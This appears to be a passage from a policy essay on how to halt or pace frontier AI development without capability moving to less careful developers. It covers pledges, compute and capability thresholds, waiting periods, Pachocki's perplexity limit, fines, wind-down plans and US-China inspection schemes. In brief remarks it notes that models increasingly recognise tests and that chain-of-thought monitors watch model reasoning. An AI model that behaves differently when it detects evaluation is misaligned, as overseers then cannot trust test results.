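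Leaders of AI developers are divided, and some are ambivalent. Altman said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In November he and Brockman defended competition between companies and countries as a check on concentrated power, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer opposes both government control and ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and points out that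 every major technological revolution has brought similar calls.

Amodei addressed this question most directly when CBS asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. He said that a single government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could" (quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). He preferred joint oversight by several elected governments, which he expected to take years. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a stronger version, in which governments develop the technology together. The executives who warn against a takeover would lose power in one, so their warnings need independent support. Forethought, which does not run an AI company, reached a similar conclusion.

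The value of *m* therefore depends on the kind of harm. A state project would probably be better than a company at preventing theft, so *m* could be well below 1 for misuse by criminals and hostile states. But *m* could be well above 1 for harm the controller does on purpose, such as surveillance or a seizure of power, because a government already has police and an army. If a merger left no work for rivals but raised total danger by half, harm would rise by 50% even without a power vacuum.

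Aschenbrenner replies that democratic institutions already control armed forces that could seize power. That protection depends on many soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. But he also notes that AI may soon replace most of a developer's employees, leaving fewer people whose cooperation an executive needs. AI could replace soldiers and officials too.

jhallard sees a related change inside the companies. While a developer depends on about 200 researchers whom it cannot replace, coercing it may break it and send them to rivals. Once AI does most of the research, a government may need to control only about 15 executives. The longer a government waits to nationalise a developer, the less capability is likely to leave with the staff, and the fewer people will be left who could refuse to help it misuse what it has taken.

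## Can a halt be designed so that capability does not move to less careful developers?

Any frontier developer can make the power-vacuum argument about its rivals. Anthropic can warn that OpenAI would take its place, OpenAI can warn about Google, and all three can warn about China. If every developer accepts the argument, none stops, and the race that several of their leaders call dangerous continues. Each developer's refusal to stop also gives the others a reason to think stopping is pointless.

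The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One is "if I don't do it, someone else will", which a scientist might offer for taking a job in weapons research. Another is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that someone who contributes an imperceptible part of a harm is responsible for that part. He didn't reject the first excuse outright, but he thought people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set.

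The objection shows that if developers all act on the power-vacuum argument, they help cause the race they fear. Each may still be right about its rivals, and a developer that stops alone may achieve little if a rival takes its place. To make the argument false, someone has to change what rivals do or what they can take over when a developer stops.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer can promise to stop if its rivals stop too. Rivals that have also stopped can't take over, but a single refusal can release everyone from the promise. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it a pledge "that never has to be kept".

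If a conditional pledge requires six rivals to agree and each has an 80% chance of doing so, it has only a 26% chance of taking effect (0.8⁶). If only the two closest rivals must agree, the chance is 64%. These figures assume that the companies decide independently, so they are too low if each company that joins makes the next more willing. Still, a developer that is serious about such a pledge should name only the few rivals that could replace it.

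OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That would shift capability to a more careful developer, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific trigger in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the other participants, who pause similar work until they have adequate precautions. Because a test result triggers the pause, a company doesn't have to guess whether its rivals are about to stop.

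Agreements like this may be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety, and proposes legal safe harbours and official guidance. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Companies would therefore find it hard to make the strongest pledges without government help, even though these pledges are meant to work without government involvement.

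### One rule for every developer above a threshold

A law can bind rival developers that refuse to sign a pledge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he proposed that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would check for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

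Amodei's November proposal goes further. As UA.News describes it, companies would assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. The law would also slow development at the frontier, either by capping the computing power that companies use to increase capability or by forbidding them to train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method and would have a regulator set the levels. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied with the law would still be liable for damage.

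A law that also covers a leading developer's rivals stops them from taking over the forbidden work and makes them more careful with the rest. The remaining danger comes from developers the law doesn't reach. If they are five times as dangerous as the developers it restrains, they must take over less than 20% of the restrained activity for the law to reduce harm.

The threshold can also fail. One based on computing power is easy to check, but it restricts less as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, then in two years a developer could train a model that would need nine times the threshold today, without crossing it. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem but depends on tests, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

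### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. If the rule covered every American developer, none would fall behind the others by obeying it. Each company could also keep selling its products and using its staff and chips, so rivals would have little to take over.

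The proposal would probably delay superintelligence only modestly, because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Amodei aimed for an extra year or two. At the same ratio of delay to waiting time, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months for each model.

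The rule could even backfire if a foreign rival ignored it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan modelled a similar restriction, in which the leading country's researchers must use an AI model that is some months old. With the restriction, the risk from the leader's own development fell from 75% to 68%, but the global risk of catastrophe rose from 80% to 87%. The restriction slows the leader most when AI models are very capable, so a follower that is still racing catches up at the most dangerous stage.

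That result assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its development. If both countries complete development, the restriction lowers global risk slightly, from 99% to 97%. Gan's test therefore supports pairing a waiting period with measures that slow foreign rivals rather than rejecting the waiting period.

Enforcement would be awkward because someone has to decide which models count as much more powerful and which research counts as safety work, and Anthropic currently makes both decisions for itself. If a law required the wait, a company might also split one big improvement into several small ones, each too minor to trigger it.

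### Shared capability limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross a capability limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. One milestone for this might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If all the leading developers kept to the limit, the first company to reach it could stop without a rival overtaking it.

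Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity. To measure it, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that scored about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. That range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

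Developers can't yet fairly compare how well their models predict text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token and makes a model look more advanced. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 1,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,250 tokens averages 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 1,500 averages 0.67 and seems far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test set that nobody had trained on.

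Perplexity also misses some progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop just short of the limit and then make large gains through later training. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) still thought perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. The bigger problem is that OpenAI has not explained what would happen to a company that crossed the limit, and no other developer is known to have accepted the proposal.

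### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators don't stop capability from moving to less careful developers, but pledges and limits are hard to enforce without them. Under Amodei's plan, they would report incidents and examine training methods as well as finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and compares it with banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks.

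The banking comparison also shows how the plan could fail. US examiners worked inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. An evaluator who relies on a company for access, or hopes to work there later, has reasons to be lenient. Evaluators also need to report to someone who can act on their findings. If they can inform only the company, its rivals still won't know whether it has really paused.

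### Fines in place of shutdown

A regulator whose only penalty is closing a developer will often decline to use it, as prosecutors seem to have done with the large auditors after Andersen's collapse. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must consider how serious and lasting the violation was. A fined developer stays in business, so its customers, chips and staff don't move to rivals. If a model is dangerous, the Commission can go further and restrict or withdraw it.

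A company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. A fine at the EU's level, 3% of a year's revenue, is about 11 days' sales, or $1.4 billion at Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. If a developer earned $5 billion by breaking a rule and had a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, about 21% of the same revenue, to deter it. Fines at the EU's level could make developers publish documents and run tests, but they probably wouldn't make a leading developer give up its lead.

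### Winding a developer down

When a government does have to close a developer, it could plan the closure in advance. Large US banks must already write plans, known as living wills, for failing without bringing down the financial system. A similar plan for an AI developer would attack the premise that rivals take over its work by controlling what they could take:

- **Weights:** a secure custodian would hold the models and account for every copy, with access only for safety research and essential customers.
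- **Chips:** the government would take over the leases and use the chips for safety research or existing services, so that competitors couldn't rent them for training.
- **Staff:** researchers would receive good pay for safety work, as Soviet weapons scientists did for civilian research.

The government might be able to afford to keep the most important staff. If a developer had 200 irreplaceable researchers and the government paid each $10 million a year, this would cost $2 billion, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. But some researchers would still leave, and no custodian could stop them from taking the methods they know. The government would also need the money and legal authority before the crisis, since a researcher can accept a competitor's offer in a day.

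### Why the White House Accord does not limit speed

The main industry-wide agreement of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, contains none of these limits. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to review the results. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though its text mentions that legislators might later turn the steps into law.

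The four layers cover how a company manages risk, but not how fast it improves its models. A developer could satisfy all four while putting half of its computing power into capability research. In Gan's model, when all the developers raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to about 4%. Writing the four layers into law would make them harder to ignore but would still let each company set its own pace.

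Gan identifies one other arrangement that would slow the race, in which every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capability. No developer could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. But companies publish late and keep some research private, and full publication would also help foreign rivals.

### Restraint between countries

A US law can't bind a Chinese developer, so any halt that relies on US law alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate.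 If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The group's Plan A describes a deal the two countries might reach in 2029. They would pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at inspected sites.

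Gan's work on agreements examines how much time a country would have to respond if the other cheated. A follower six months behind needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped, because part of its progress comes from learning from the leader, and that help fades as the gap closes. If *u* is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, then:

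catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

With *u* at 3.9, a six-month lead gives about 12 months. Gan assumed the 12-month figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project, and worked backwards from it to find how much the follower must be learning.

The time to respond shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey. Neither improves its models, but both keep adding chips, so a country that started cheating later would advance faster. Inspectors would therefore have to find violations more quickly, which costs more. Gan compares the monitoring needed to deter cheating with the most that either country would pay for, which in the example is 0.056 expected discoveries a month:

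| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up by cheating | Monitoring needed (expected discoveries a month) | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, far short of Plan A's five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost makes it not worthwhile from the start. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months, because the pause becomes safer and so worth more to them. An agreement would be much harder between two countries with equal computing power, because a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original cost of monitoring.

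Gan chose the values that countries place on winning and surviving, so the dates are illustrative. The example also treats a temporary Chinese lead as decisive, although in the same model the United States would still finish first if it restarted on schedule after 36 months. The more robust lesson is that inspections have to become faster or cheaper as a pause goes on.

Negotiations between the United States and China are still far from producing an inspection system. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November. The hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but it doesn't limit training or let either country inspect the other's data centres.

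### What the critics fear

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. In 2025 David Sacks accused the company of using fear to win such rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, similarly argued that Amodei's November plan would let the leading companies shut out new competitors through rules that only companies with many lawyers can afford to follow. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei now opposes a broad federal override.

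The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. His point is less reassuring about the technical standards that will follow the debate, because few outsiders will read them. A high threshold would protect most start-ups from the cost of the rules, but it would exempt more of the developers to which capability could move, so legislators can't fully satisfy both concerns.

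Le Pogam also fears that one regulator would be able to shut down the whole industry. He complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but none about controlling the officials. Amodei did address this in June, when he wanted to limit the power to four kinds of risk and guard against political favouritism. Judge Lin's finding that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism shows why such limits matter. A regulator that had to publish its tests, give reasons and face quick court review would be harder to misuse, but slower to act in an emergency.

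The economist Robin Hanson doubts that pause rules would work. In a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, readers quote him as arguing that we have little reason to expect dramatic gains soon in our ability to control AI, so a pause might give us time that nobody could use well. He also wrote that the number of countries and companies able to afford powerful AI is rising fast. By one reader's summary, he thinks regulation is unlikely to work and could delay extremely valuable technology if it did. Another reader answered that a pause could help even without brilliant new ideas, because haste makes companies careless with the safety methods they already have. OpenAI's 11-day pause in 2026 supports that reply, since the company used it to find and fix flaws in its defences.

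Evasion is a more serious problem for long pauses than for short ones. One reader, a machine-learning engineer, argued that researchers have more ideas than computing power and would use a pause to make training more efficient. The engineer also claimed that models which run on a single graphics card now match the best models of a year ago. If so, small developers could match the most advanced models from before the pause in about a year, even if inspectors watched every large data centre. A pause of a few months could end before that happened, but a five-year pause would also need rules on smaller computers, which would take much more intrusive inspections to enforce.
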